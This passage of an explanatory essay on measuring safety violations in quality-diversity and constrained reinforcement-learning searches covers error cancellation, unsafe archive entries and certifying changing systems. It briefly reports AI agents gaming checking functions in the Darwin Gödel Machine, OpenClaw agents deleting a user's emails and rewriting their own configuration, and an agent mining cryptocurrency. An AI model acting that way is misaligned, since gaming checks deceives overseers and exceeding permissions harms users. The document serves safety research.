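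The score may also be misleading. In one experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, coding agents modified themselves to stop a language model from hallucinating tool use. One agent in the archive got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage, by satisfying the checking functions without solving the problem. Another scored lower, at 1.67, but did reduce the hallucinations somewhat. A user who took the highest-scoring agent would get the one that gamed the test, and re-running the same test would not expose it. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification because they had found that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see them.

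### Unsafe entries kept on purpose

Some archives hold unsafe or unusable solutions by design. In *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019) used the amount by which a solution violates each constraint as a feature of the grid. They divided each feature into five levels, from no violation to more than 1. Each cell holds the best solution for one combination of levels, so an engineer can see how much performance would improve if a limit were looser.

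With two constraints that set upper limits, this grid has 25 cells, and only one holds a solution that satisfies both, so 96% of a full archive would be infeasible. The algorithm picks parents at random from the whole grid, so most new candidates would descend from infeasible solutions. This can help when the search has to pass through bad designs to get from one good design to another. On some of a standard set of 18 problems, though, the basic method could not compete with the best specialized algorithms, especially where a constraint required an exact value.

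Two-population methods keep infeasible candidates in a separate group. The feasible group evolves towards higher performance, and the infeasible group evolves towards smaller constraint violations. A child whose feasibility differs from its parents' moves to the other group. Some quality-diversity versions keep both groups in every cell. These methods keep infeasible candidates to produce feasible descendants, and nobody is meant to use the infeasible candidates themselves.

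These methods mostly deal with feasibility constraints, where an entry that violates a constraint is useless but not dangerous. If the grid's features were safety limits, nearly every cell would hold the best-performing solution for some level of danger. Engineers might learn a lot from that grid, but they should not run most of the solutions in it.

Such entries belong to the final archive if the user receives them. Extract-ME keeps up to eight solutions in each cell while it runs but returns only the top one. An archive measure can ignore the others as long as the algorithm leaves them out of its output. Fioravanzo and Iacca's method returns its infeasible solutions, so they count, because a user can run them by mistake.

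For an archive like that, the share of unsafe elites and the worst-elite measure are high by construction, so the user learns very little from them. The expected violation rate is more useful, provided it allows for people breaking the rule. Suppose users of the 25-cell grid take the one feasible elite 99% of the time and, because of a labelling error, pick at random the other 1%. If the infeasible elites always break the limit, the violation rate is 1% of 96%, or just under 1%. Removing the infeasible elites before release would bring it to zero.

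Working memory is harder to separate from product in open-ended searches over agents. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also rewrite the procedure by which they modify themselves. Like the original, the search keeps weak agents as possible ancestors. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its performance and falls with the number of its children that compiled. Being so inclusive makes the archive useful to the search but a poor list of agents to deploy. If somebody later resumes the search from the archive, its unsafe entries will also produce new candidates, and testing them risks evaluation harm.

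### Harmless evaluations and a dangerous archive

A search can do no damage while it runs and still produce something dangerous. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, a demonstration using a program that a small American drug company had built to propose new medicines. The program normally penalizes molecules that it predicts to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers had it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and many new molecules that the program predicted to be more toxic than those agents.

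This search produced a list of high scorers with no cells and was not a quality-diversity search, but it clearly shows that the two harms are separate. Each evaluation was a calculation on an ordinary computer and could not have poisoned anyone, so a count of violations during the search would have been zero. All of the danger came from how someone could use the list.

It is less certain how dangerous the archive is. Its 40,000 entries are molecules that a model predicted to be toxic, and many may be less toxic than predicted or impossible to make. The team made none of them. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers were uneasy about having run the program at all and decided not to narrow down the results or test any substance. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told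 the magazine that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought the ease of generating so many candidates could still speed up the making of lethal weapons.

A low success rate would not make the list safe, because the relevant user is a hostile one, who would look for the most dangerous entry that somebody could actually make. Even if 39,999 of the 40,000 elites were harmless, the list could still do great harm. The worst elite is therefore a better measure of safety here than the share of unsafe elites.

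Deleting the archive does not remove the risk. Urbina and colleagues wrote that they could erase the molecules, but "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". When a search takes six hours, anyone with the software who knows the method can rebuild the archive by the next day. The team withheld details of its method from publication, and Sean Ekins, the company's head and a co-author, later said that the journal's editor and reviewers cut more of them.

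The authors therefore mainly proposed controls on access to the search. They suggested waiting lists with checks on users' credentials, and an interface through which the company could limit how many molecules a user generates. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such regulation might be premature without evidence that the technology could readily lead to weapons. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes tiered access for hazardous data that researchers do want to share, with an outside organization running the programme.

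### Archives that keep changing

All these measures assume that the archive has stopped changing. In an open-ended search, it never does. In the version of their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Sheth and colleagues put in symbols their argument that a single safety check is not enough. Let A_t be the artifact, or product, that the system makes at time t, and let h(A) ≥ 0 be the harm it does. M_t stands for what an observer can predict after seeing everything up to time t. The observer's estimate of the risk from a future artifact A is

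R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t].

The artifact is acceptably safe if R_t(A) ≤ ε, where ε is now a tolerance instead of noise. Certification over time fails if there are times t < t′ < t* such that

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

In words, the observer at time t judges one future artifact to be acceptable, but a still later artifact is above the tolerance.

Both estimates in this condition are made at time t. An observer who worked out both would already know that the later artifact was too risky, and the mistake would be to assume that the first certificate applied to it. The condition does not describe a worse case, in which the observer expects the later artifact to be safe and discovers the harm only once it exists. Sheth and colleagues cover that case when they argue that artifacts become harder for an observer to predict as they become more novel.

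The condition also doesn't specify a probability. If each new artifact had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of being unacceptable, a search that produced 50,000 artifacts would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one unacceptable artifact. A search that never ends can stay below a fixed total risk only if the risk per artifact shrinks fast enough. For example, if the first artifact has a 0.1% chance of being unacceptable and the chance halves with each new artifact, the total risk can never exceed 0.2%. The definition of open-endedness doesn't require the risk to shrink this way.

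A simple remedy for an ordinary archive is to copy it, re-evaluate every elite in the copy and use only that copy while the search continues. The certificate then applies to a fixed set of solutions, although it may still fail if the conditions of use change.

Testing a solution at release isn't enough if the solution changes itself afterwards. Sheth and colleagues cite two reports about OpenClaw, a software agent that acts on its user's behalf. In one, the agent had been instructed to ask before acting, but it lost that instruction when its working memory filled up and the software condensed the contents. It then began deleting the user's emails. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and its behaviour drifted for two weeks before anyone noticed. A test on the first day would not have covered either agent in its changed state.

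## Ways to count violations over a whole search

Even with a complete log of every evaluation, a search can look safe or dangerous depending on how someone adds the log up. Suppose a walking robot tests eight gaits, and the load on its knee motor must not go above 5 newton-metres. The peak loads are 3, 6, 2, 9, 4, 6, 3 and 3. Subtracting the limit from each load gives the excess:

−2, +1, −3, +4, −1, +1, −2, −2.

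Let gᵢ = s(xᵢ) − h be the excess in evaluation i, where s is the safety function and h is its limit. A positive excess is a violation. Let N be the number of evaluations and B the safety budget. The symbol [g]₊ means the larger of g and zero, so [4]₊ is 4 and [−3]₊ is 0.

| Measure | Formula | Value here | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | V = number of i with gᵢ > 0 | 3 | Severity, and the number of tests |
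| Rate per evaluation | V / N | 37.5% | Severity, and the total number of accidents |
| Summed excess | Σ [gᵢ]₊ | 6 | Whether the harm came all at once |
| Worst excess | largest [gᵢ]₊ | 4 | How often violations happened |
| Time of first violation | smallest i with gᵢ > 0 | 2 | Everything afterwards |
| Longest run | most violations in a row | 1 | Severity, and scattered violations |
| Time to recover | average number of evaluations from the start of a run of violations to the next safe one | 1 | The number of runs |
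| Share of safety budget | V / B | 60% if B is 5 | Severity, and how many tests it took |

The last evaluation is safe, so a report on the final gait alone would mention no problem at all.

### Choosing between the measures

The right measure depends on how the damage happens. If every overload wears the gears a little, in proportion to the excess, the summed excess is a good guide. If the gears survive anything up to 8 newton-metres and strip above that, only the fourth test matters, so the worst excess is the better measure. The summed excess would be the same for one test at 6 newton-metres over the limit as for six tests at 1 over.

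The count and the rate can also lead to different conclusions. The invented search B had 10 violations in 10,000 tests. At the same rate, a run as long as the one Calamita and colleagues used, 2.56 million evaluations, would have 2,560 violations. The rate is useful for comparing algorithms that ran for different lengths of time, but repair costs depend on the count.

The time of the first violation matters most when the budget is zero, because that violation ends the search. If violations were independent, the first would come on average at about the 25th evaluation in search A, which has a 4% violation rate, and at about the 1,000th in search B. A single run can be far from these averages, so one early violation is weak evidence that an algorithm is dangerous.

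A safety budget also changes the other measures. With a budget of 3, the search in the example would stop after its sixth test, and its violation rate would be 50% instead of 37.5%. The rate is higher because the stopping rule makes the log end on a violation, not because the search has become more dangerous.

Only three of the measures depend on the order of the tests. If the same eight results had come in the order −2, −3, −1, +1, +4, +1, −2, −2, the count, rate, summed excess and worst excess would be unchanged. But the first violation would come at the fourth test, and the longest run and the time to recover would both rise to 3. This order is worse for a motor that needs to cool down between overloads.

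### Error cancellation

Adding up the excesses, including the negative ones, gives −4, which looks safe. The running total goes −2, −1, −4, 0, −1, 0, −2, −4 and never rises above zero, so an alarm set to go off at any positive total would miss all three overloads. Both totals are misleading because they let light loads cancel heavy ones, even though a light load does not repair a gear.

This problem has a name in the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of a program that learns by acting while it keeps some cost within a limit. The program uses one policy, or rule for choosing actions, in each episode and may change it before the next. Researchers try to prove that its total violation over K episodes cannot grow too fast. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, pointed out that such proofs use two different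 totals. For a single constraint, they are

Σ [Vₖ − α]₊ and Σ (Vₖ − α),

where Vₖ is the expected cost of the policy in episode k and α is the limit. A bound on the first total implies a bound on the second, but not the other way round, because the second allows what Efroni and colleagues call "error cancellations".

If a policy alternates between 1 over the limit and 1 under it for 10,000 episodes, the signed total is zero and the sum of the positive parts is 5,000. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call these totals weak and strong regret, respectively. In their example, a vehicle crashes into a wall in one episode and drives too cautiously in the next, but the later caution does not make up for the crash.

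The signed total is popular partly because it comes naturally out of a common type of algorithm. A Lagrangian method gives the safety cost a weight λ in the program's objective, raises the weight after a violation and lowers it after a safe episode:

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η gₖ).

Here gₖ is the excess in episode k and η sets how fast the weight changes. The weight rises by at least η gₖ in each episode, so if it starts at zero, the signed total cannot exceed the final weight divided by η. A proof that the weight stays small therefore also proves that the signed total stays small.

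With η = 1, the weight after each of the eight gait tests would be 0, 1, 0, 4, 3, 4, 2 and 0. By the end, the safe tests have removed the weight that the overloads added, so the method can take risks again. This tends to make the policy swing back and forth across the limit. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the weaker guarantees to these oscillations, which keep the individual policies from meeting the constraint even approximately. Müller and colleagues agree that the algorithms are at fault, not just the proofs.

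A bound on the positive parts is much more informative than a bound on the signed total, because it limits how many serious violations can occur. If the summed excess over a whole search is R, at most R/ε evaluations can have gone over the limit by more than ε. In the gait example, R is 6, so at most three tests could have been more than 2 over, and only one was. If R grows more slowly than the number of episodes, serious violations must become rare.

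Efroni and colleagues proved bounds on the positive parts for algorithms that solve a large linear program in every episode. For Lagrangian methods, which need less computation, they could bound only the signed total, and they left open whether the positive parts could be bounded too. Müller and colleagues proved such a bound for an efficient Lagrangian algorithm in problems with a finite number of states and actions. Their method reduces the swings by rewarding some randomness in the policy and shrinking the weight slightly at every step.

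Both totals are still in use. The main algorithm in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) has a bound on a total that allows cancellation. A modified version, which accumulates only positive estimated violations, has a bound on what the paper calls "hard" violation. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) defines constraint violation as [Σ (Vₖ − b)]₊, where b is the limit. This notation can mislead because the plus sign is outside the sum, so it applies only after cancellation, and the eight gait tests would score zero.

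Recent work suggests that an algorithm does not have to make up for past violations by being more cautious later. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, studied a program that picks a controller from a ready-made library before each episode, much as a user picks a gait from an archive. For each choice, their method calculates a new weight from its current predictions. The weight is zero if the predicted cost is within the limit. Otherwise, it is just large enough to bring the predicted cost back within the limit, up to a cap.

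Pandit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone with six controllers and a simulated building with eight thermostat schedules. The drone could overshoot its target height by at most 1.75 centimetres on average. The method's summed excess was 6 to 9 times lower than that of two methods that adjust their weight by the signed total. Those two methods crossed the limit about four times as often on the drone and about nine times as often on the building. The new method also had the smallest total shortfall in performance on the drone, 57 compared with 88 and 94.

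The shortfall in that comparison also leaves out negative values, because an unsafe policy can outperform the best safe one, and its surplus would then cancel poor performance elsewhere. In one test, Pandit and colleagues capped the weight too low for the building. Discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day, almost three times the limit of 10, and the building used less energy than under the best policy that met the limit.

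### Cancellation inside an average

Adding only the positive parts can still miss violations if each term is already an average. In the formulas above, Vₖ is a policy's expected cost, not its cost in a single episode. A policy can have a low expected cost and still cause rare disasters, like the robot that did all its damage in one run out of 1,000. The sum of positive parts can therefore be zero even though some episodes go far over the limit.

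In the main version of Pandit and colleagues' problem, the expected cost is also an average over starting conditions. A policy can overshoot badly with a heavy payload and still comply if it overshoots less with a light one. Pandit and colleagues also prove results in which the limit applies separately to each starting condition. Even there, the cost is averaged over the program's random choice of controller and the noise in the episode. Removing all the cancellation requires taking the positive part of each observed cost before any averaging, which gives a total at least as large.

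Experiments have the same problem when researchers group episodes together. *CSPO*, a 2026 paper discussed below, calls an epoch (a stretch of training) unsafe if the average cost of its episodes is above the limit. If each epoch contains two gait tests, the average excesses in the example are −0.5, +0.5, 0 and −2, so one epoch in four is unsafe. If each contains four tests, the averages are 0 and −1, so neither epoch is unsafe. The same eight tests therefore have a violation rate of 37.5% when counted individually, 25% in pairs and zero in groups of four.

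The best-known search-time measure in reinforcement learning is also an average. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the cost rate, which is the average cost over all of training. With cost cₜ at time step t and T steps in total, it is

(1/T) Σ cₜ.

Ray and colleagues proposed the measure because researchers had no agreed way to compare how safely programs explore. Some papers compared learning curves by eye and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted how often a program entered an undesired state. Ray and colleagues favoured counting, and wanted the measure to cover everything the program did in training, not just its behaviour in separate tests. The measure accompanied OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing whether programs respect safety constraints while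 they learn.

The cost rate works well when every unit of cost is a harm in itself, such as a collision, because there are no negative collisions to cancel the others. It works less well when cost is a quantity that does harm only above a limit. The average load in the eight gait tests is 4.5, below the limit of 5. The difference of −0.5 is the signed total, −4, divided by eight, so comparing an average with a limit again lets loads below the limit cancel loads above it.

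### How often, how badly and for how long

Later proposals add measures that distinguish between patterns with the same average cost. In 2024, safe-exploration researchers suggested measuring the longest run of consecutive costly steps. Ten costly steps spread over an hour may mean a robot keeps brushing against an obstacle, while ten in a row may mean it is stuck against one.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports three numbers for the whole of training: the violation rate, the average size of a violation and the average cost. Knowing only one of them is not enough to work out the others. The paper's method aims to reduce the swings of Lagrangian methods with a technique from control engineering that estimates disturbances and corrects for them. In one comparison with an existing method, on a simulated racing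 car, the best setting cut the violation rate by 74% (from 79.25% to 20.43%), the average size of a violation by about 90% and the average cost by 67%.

Two methods can rank in opposite orders by violation rate and by average violation size. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues removed one component of their method on the same task, the violation rate was 65.40% and the average size was 13.99. When they removed a different component instead, the rate was lower, at 54.08%, but the average size was higher, at 15.23. Which version is safer depends on whether large violations do disproportionate damage.

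"Average size" also needs a definition. In the gait example, the summed excess of 6 averages 2 per violation but 0.75 per evaluation. The average per violation can rise when a search becomes safer. If the two tests that were 1 over the limit had stayed within it, the average per violation would rise from 2 to 4, while the average per evaluation would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) introduces measures of violation and recovery because average cost does not show how often a policy breaks its limit or how quickly it corrects itself. Violation frequency is the share of epochs in which the average cost is above the limit. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the policy complies again. The paper also measures how much of its reward a policy keeps while it recovers.

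A slower recovery can be preferable. On a simulated humanoid, Belouadah and colleagues' method recovered in an average of 2.33 epochs when the safety cost responded weakly to changes in the policy, and 6.17 when it responded strongly. They attribute the difference to deliberate caution, because a large correction in a sensitive region could overshoot the limit and lose reward.

The average recovery time can also improve when a search has more violations. Suppose one search has a single run of 20 violations, which gives it a recovery time of 20. A second search has the same run plus 19 single violations, each followed by a safe test. Its average recovery time is 39/20, or 1.95, although it had nearly twice as many violations. A run that is still going when the search ends has no recovery time, and leaving it out of the average removes the worst case. Reporting the length of the longest run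 avoids both problems.

Measures based on order need care in quality-diversity search. In reinforcement learning, neighbouring episodes usually test almost the same policy, so a long run of violations means the policy has stayed unsafe. MAP-Elites picks parents at random, so consecutive candidates may have nothing in common. If search A's 400 violations were scattered at random over its 10,000 evaluations, its longest run would usually be two or three. A run of 20 would point to a specific cause, such as a damaged joint that makes every gait fail. When a computer tests candidates in parallel, their order in the log may be arbitrary, so counting violations by batch or by family of related candidates makes more sense.

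### What to divide by

Many reinforcement-learning papers count violations by time step, while quality-diversity papers usually count them by evaluation. Suppose each of the eight gaits runs for 500 time steps, and each of the three violating gaits overloads the motor for 5 of them. The violation rate is 37.5% per evaluation but only 15/4,000, or 0.375%, per time step, a hundredfold difference for the same robot.

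Dividing by time steps also favours programs that do nothing useful. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026), a program has to reach a goal in a simulated maze while avoiding penalised areas. An episode ends at the goal or after 1,000 steps, although the maze takes fewer than 100. Several of the tested programs overcorrected for the penalties and got stuck in corners. A program that takes 5 penalised steps and then waits in a corner until step 1,000 has a rate of 0.5%, while one that takes 5 penalised steps and reaches the goal after 100 steps has a rate of 5%.

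To avoid this, Girstl and colleagues count the training episodes in which the program reaches the goal and stays within every cost limit:

number of episodes i with (goal reached) and Cⱼ(i) ≤ bⱼ for every constraint j.

Here Cⱼ(i) is the cost of type j in episode i, and bⱼ is its limit. The count covers every episode of training, and readers don't have to weigh reward against cost. But an episode that fails harmlessly and one that ends in disaster both add nothing. Girstl and colleagues consider this insensitivity to extreme costs a strength because it makes the measure more stable. That is reasonable for measuring how well a program learns, but someone who has to pay for the damage would want to know about the extremes.

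### Which tests to count

Some measures leave out the beginning of training. Belouadah and colleagues, for example, compute violation frequency only after the first 30% of the training budget. This shows how well a method stays within its limit once it has had time to learn, but in a real search the early tests use the same hardware as the late ones. On Pandit and colleagues' simulated drone, the two older methods started with a safety weight of zero, so they ignored the limit at first. They took about 10,000 episodes to settle down, and a measure that started after that would miss more than half of their total violation.

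The limit can also change during training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues avoid sudden corrections by giving the program a target that starts at its current cost and gradually falls to the real limit. The program would have no excess over that target at the start of training, however dangerous it was. The count should use the real limit, because evaluation harm depends on it.

Researchers usually repeat an experiment with several random seeds, which are starting numbers for the random choices in a run, and average the results. The average can hide how much the runs differ, which matters to an engineer who has one physical robot and gets only one run. In experiments by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, one standard Lagrangian method had an average violation rate of 64% on the racing-car task, with a spread of 23 percentage points either way.

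Some averages leave out the worst runs. Girstl and colleagues use the interquartile mean because it is less sensitive to outliers. It drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Suppose eight of ten runs have no violations and the other two have 500 each. The ordinary mean is 100 violations per run, but the interquartile mean is zero. For a safety measure, it is better to report the worst run as well as the average.

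Logging only the candidates that the archive accepts causes the largest omission. If the archive in the gait example rejects every gait that overloads the motor, a log of accepted gaits contains five safe tests and no violations. Any search that penalizes danger, such as search A, rejects unsafe candidates more often than safe ones, so a violation rate computed only from accepted candidates will be too low.

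The count should also include violations in trial runs. Researchers often run an algorithm many times to choose its settings, then report only the runs that use those settings. Trial runs in a simulator use computing time, but on a physical robot they wear out the same motors as the reported runs. A search that looks safe in the published run may have needed dozens of dangerous trial runs beforehand.

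### What zero violations can show

A search with no violations may still have a real risk of one. If each test independently breaks the limit with probability p, the chance of seeing no violations in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

If 10,000 independent tests produce no violations, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, a violation rate above about 0.03%. A rate just below that is still possible and would produce about three violations in the next 10,000 tests. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 tests without a violation.

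However, the tests in a search are not independent, because children resemble their parents and MAP-Elites often tests near-copies of the same solution. If the 10,000 candidates fell into 100 families, and the members of each family were either all safe or all unsafe, the clean record would provide only as much evidence as 100 independent tests. The bound on the share of unsafe families would then be about 3%.

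The bound also applies only to the kind of candidate that the search has already tested. As a search for fast gaits improves, its candidates may put more load on the motor, so a lack of violations among slow gaits is weak evidence that fast ones are safe. The problem is worse in an open-ended search, which is designed to move towards candidates unlike those in the log.

The bound also depends on how reliably the monitor detects violations. If a sensor detects each violation with probability q, the bound rises to about 3/(qn). If it catches half of all violations, for example, the violation rate could still be as high as about 0.06% after 10,000 tests with no detections. If nobody is measuring the relevant kind of harm, as when the ROME agent began mining cryptocurrency, q is zero and a clean log sets no limit on the rate.

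Some algorithms offer a guarantee before the search begins instead of an estimate afterwards. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out to keep the total number of violations in training as low as possible. Their program learns a model of its environment and uses it to predict the cost of each policy before trying it. Since the model may be wrong, the program adds a penalty to the predicted cost, based on

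u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8 n(s, a)) · ln(4K|S||A| / δ) ).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible states and actions, n(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried action a in state s, and K is the number of training episodes. The penalty is larger for actions the program has tried less often in a given state. If the program uses a policy whose predicted cost plus penalty is within the limit in every training episode, then all of these policies are safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

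Covering a whole search in this way requires little extra caution. With 100 states, 4 actions, 1,000 earlier tries of each action and δ = 0.05, the penalty u rises by only 29%, from 0.36 for a single episode to 0.46 for 1,000 episodes, because the number of episodes appears only inside a logarithm.

The "zero violations" guarantee applies to a policy's expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. Ma and colleagues also found the full penalty so conservative that there may be no policy that satisfies it. Their practical version therefore scales the penalty up when the observed cost is above the limit and down when it is below. This version greatly reduced the number of unsafe episodes in their continuous-control experiments, but the proof covers only the full penalty.

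## Whether safety of one kind implies safety of the other

Three inferences depend on premises that real searches often fail to meet: that a search log without violations proves the archive is safe, that a safe archive proves nothing went wrong during the search, and that a search that avoids danger must return worse solutions.

### From safe evaluations to a safe archive

If a search broke no safety limit, then no elite broke one when it was tested, because every elite was once a candidate. A later use of an elite will be safe if it goes the way the test went. The inference from a safe search to a safe archive therefore holds only if the test measured the candidate accurately, the conditions of use match those of the test, the safety limit covers every harm that use can cause, and people use one elite at a time.

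Accuracy can fail even with a perfect sensor, because of the lucky elites described earlier. Suppose that ten of a search's 10,000 gaits overload the knee motor in 10% of runs and the rest never do. If each gait is tested once, there is a 35% chance that all ten pass and the log contains no violations. If they are also the fastest of their kind, all ten will be in the archive.

The same trouble can arise if "safe" only means that the expected cost is within a limit, because a policy can meet the limit and still have rare accidents. *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that any limit above zero encodes an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk. If the limit is exactly zero, unsafe events have probability zero, because costs cannot be negative.

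A safe elite can become unsafe when conditions change. A gait that puts 4.6 newton-metres on the knee motor is within the limit of 5. If the user's robot carries a payload that raises every load by 10%, the load becomes 5.06, and the gait exceeds the limit every time. Elites are especially likely to become unsafe when faster gaits strain the motor more, because the search then fills its cells with gaits just under the limit.

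A user can weaken this premise by stating how much change to allow for. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies trained in a simulator. It assumes that the real machine departs from the simulator's predictions by no more than a known amount, and requires a policy that meets the cost limit under every model within that range. The policy is then safe on the real machine as long as the gap is no wider than assumed.

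The limit may also cover the wrong harm. The clearest example is the search for toxic molecules, which is harmless to run but whose results are dangerous to use. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies a program that explores an environment under one cost limit and is given its task, along with a possibly different cost limit for use, only afterwards. For instance, a driving program might explore under a limit on collisions and later have to drive under a limit on energy.

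This program may also deliver a policy that it has never run, because it calculates the policy from a learned model. No test of that policy exists, safe or unsafe, so the clean exploration log cannot vouch for it. The program instead requires

V̂(π) + U(π) ≤ τ*.

Here V̂(π) is the model's predicted cost for policy π, U(π) is an upper bound on the model's error for that policy, and τ* is the limit in use. The delivered policy is safe because of the error bound.

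Elites that are safe alone can be dangerous together. Two robots that each draw 6 amps can safely take turns on a 10-amp circuit, but running both at once will overload it. Switching between elites can also exceed a limit that each stays within alone. Suppose two policies each have a safety cost of at most 10 per episode, which is the limit. If a robot follows the first until the cost reaches 8, then switches to the second, which adds 5 from that position, the total is 13.

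Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, switches between a new policy and a cautious fallback policy, so it has to deal with this problem. Before each action, it checks whether

c + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d.

Here c is the cost so far in the episode, d is the limit, and Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a in the current state s and then finishing with the fallback. The factor γᵗ gives later costs less weight. If the condition holds, the robot takes the new policy's action; otherwise, it switches to the fallback. Most archives record only how an elite performed from the usual starting position, which is not enough for this check.

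If all four premises hold, the archive is safe, because every use repeats a test. If the premises hold and an elite breaks the limit in use, it must also have broken the limit in its test, so an unsafe archive can show that the search was unsafe.

### From a safe archive to a safe search

A safe archive cannot show that the search was safe. Suppose a search of 10,000 evaluations produces an archive of 200 elites, all of them safe. The search may have had anywhere from 0 to 9,800 violations, because the archive has no record of the discarded candidates. A safe archive is stronger evidence of a safe search when the search keeps nearly everything it tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

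Users can also delete or block unsafe contents after the search, which makes the archive safer but not the search. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) tested a filter of this kind on tutoring software. Such software often learns from signs of engagement because engagement is easier to measure than learning, so it may hold students' attention without teaching them much.

In Olukola and Rahimi's simplest experiment, the program chose between two actions. One earned an engagement reward of 1, taught the student nothing and broke the constraint. The other earned 0.6 and taught the student something. They trained each method for 20,000 episodes and repeated the experiment ten times. When trained without the constraint, the program broke it in 99.8% of the last 1,000 episodes.

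The filter blocked the bad action only at evaluation, so training was identical to training with no constraint, and nearly every episode contained a violation once the program's behavior had stabilized. (One line of the results, labelled as filtering in training, lists a violation rate of zero, but this conflicts with the paper's description of the method and fits the filtered output instead.) Anyone who inspected only the filtered program would have found no violations. The students were simulated, but the same training on real students would have wasted most of their time.

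Olukola and Rahimi's method, also called MC-CPO, applies its constraints during training. It offers only lessons whose prerequisites the student has mastered, and it keeps raising the penalty on other harms while the program exceeds its limits. In the two-action experiment, its violation rate fell to 0.07% and its reward was 0.600, about the maximum for a safe program. The filtered program's reward was only 0.0005 because it had learned to choose the bad action almost every time, and the filter didn't replace that action with a useful one. A filter that substituted the best permitted action would also have earned 0.6, so the low reward is due to this filter, not to filtering in general.

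A longer experiment with a chain of five lessons gave a less one-sided result. The filtered program never took the bad action and earned 2.94, while MC-CPO earned 3.54 but chose the bad action 30% of the time. The measured harm from engagement without learning, which could reach about 4.9, fell only from 4.64 with no constraint to 3.63 with the filter, because the filtered program kept giving lessons that taught nothing new.

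### Whether fewer violations must cost quality

In the two-action experiment, the method that avoided violations during training also found the best safe program, so safety during a search does not always reduce quality. It can do so when unsafe solutions separate the starting point from the best ones, because a method like SafeOpt cannot cross them. For example, if strides of 20 to 30 centimetres overload the motor, such a search will never get from a stride of 15 centimetres to faster, safe gaits with strides of 30 to 40 centimetres. A search that accepts a few overloads can reach them.

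The guarantee for ActSafe, a method that As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name, has this limitation. ActSafe starts with some policies that the user knows to be safe and adds others that are close enough to them. Let R be the set of policies that it could reach in a given number of such expansions if it knew the environment to within a small tolerance ε. After enough episodes, with high probability, the policy π̃ that it delivers satisfies

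max J(π) − J(π̃) ≤ ε, with the maximum over all π in R,

where J is the expected reward. If the best safe policy lies outside R, the guarantee puts no limit on how much better it is than π̃.

Experiments by As and colleagues also showed a loss of quality. On two simulated balancing tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe did not violate safety limits while it learned. Two less cautious methods did, but ended with higher rewards. On tasks where the program's input is camera images, ActSafe earned slightly less reward than an earlier method called LAMBDA, but violated safety limits much less. These runs began with 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the data, in which violations were not penalized. On a real robot, those steps would count towards evaluation harm.

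Caution may also use up tests. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) describes a phone company that tries out power settings on its base stations and has to maintain a minimum quality of service throughout. The paper's search program can apply any option at reduced strength, and it starts with one strength that is safe for every option. It has to test at that strength until it has enough data to go higher safely. The paper shows that this forced phase adds to the number of tests needed. A search with a fixed number of tests would have fewer left for comparing the good options.

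### Cumulative and simple regret

A theorem about rewards offers another argument for a trade-off. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, study a program that has n tests to spread over K options with unknown average payoffs and must then recommend one option. Let μ* be the best average payoff, Iₜ the option tested in round t, and Jₙ the final recommendation. The program's two kinds of loss are

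- cumulative regret, Rₙ = Σ [μ* − μ(Iₜ)], the payoff lost by testing inferior options;
- simple regret, rₙ = μ* − μ(Jₙ), the payoff lost by recommending an inferior option.

Whether cumulative or simple regret matters depends on who suffers when a test goes badly. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every test is also a patient's treatment, so cumulative regret matters. A company comparing face creams before launch cares mainly about the cream it will sell, so simple regret matters. This difference resembles the one between evaluation harm and deployment harm.

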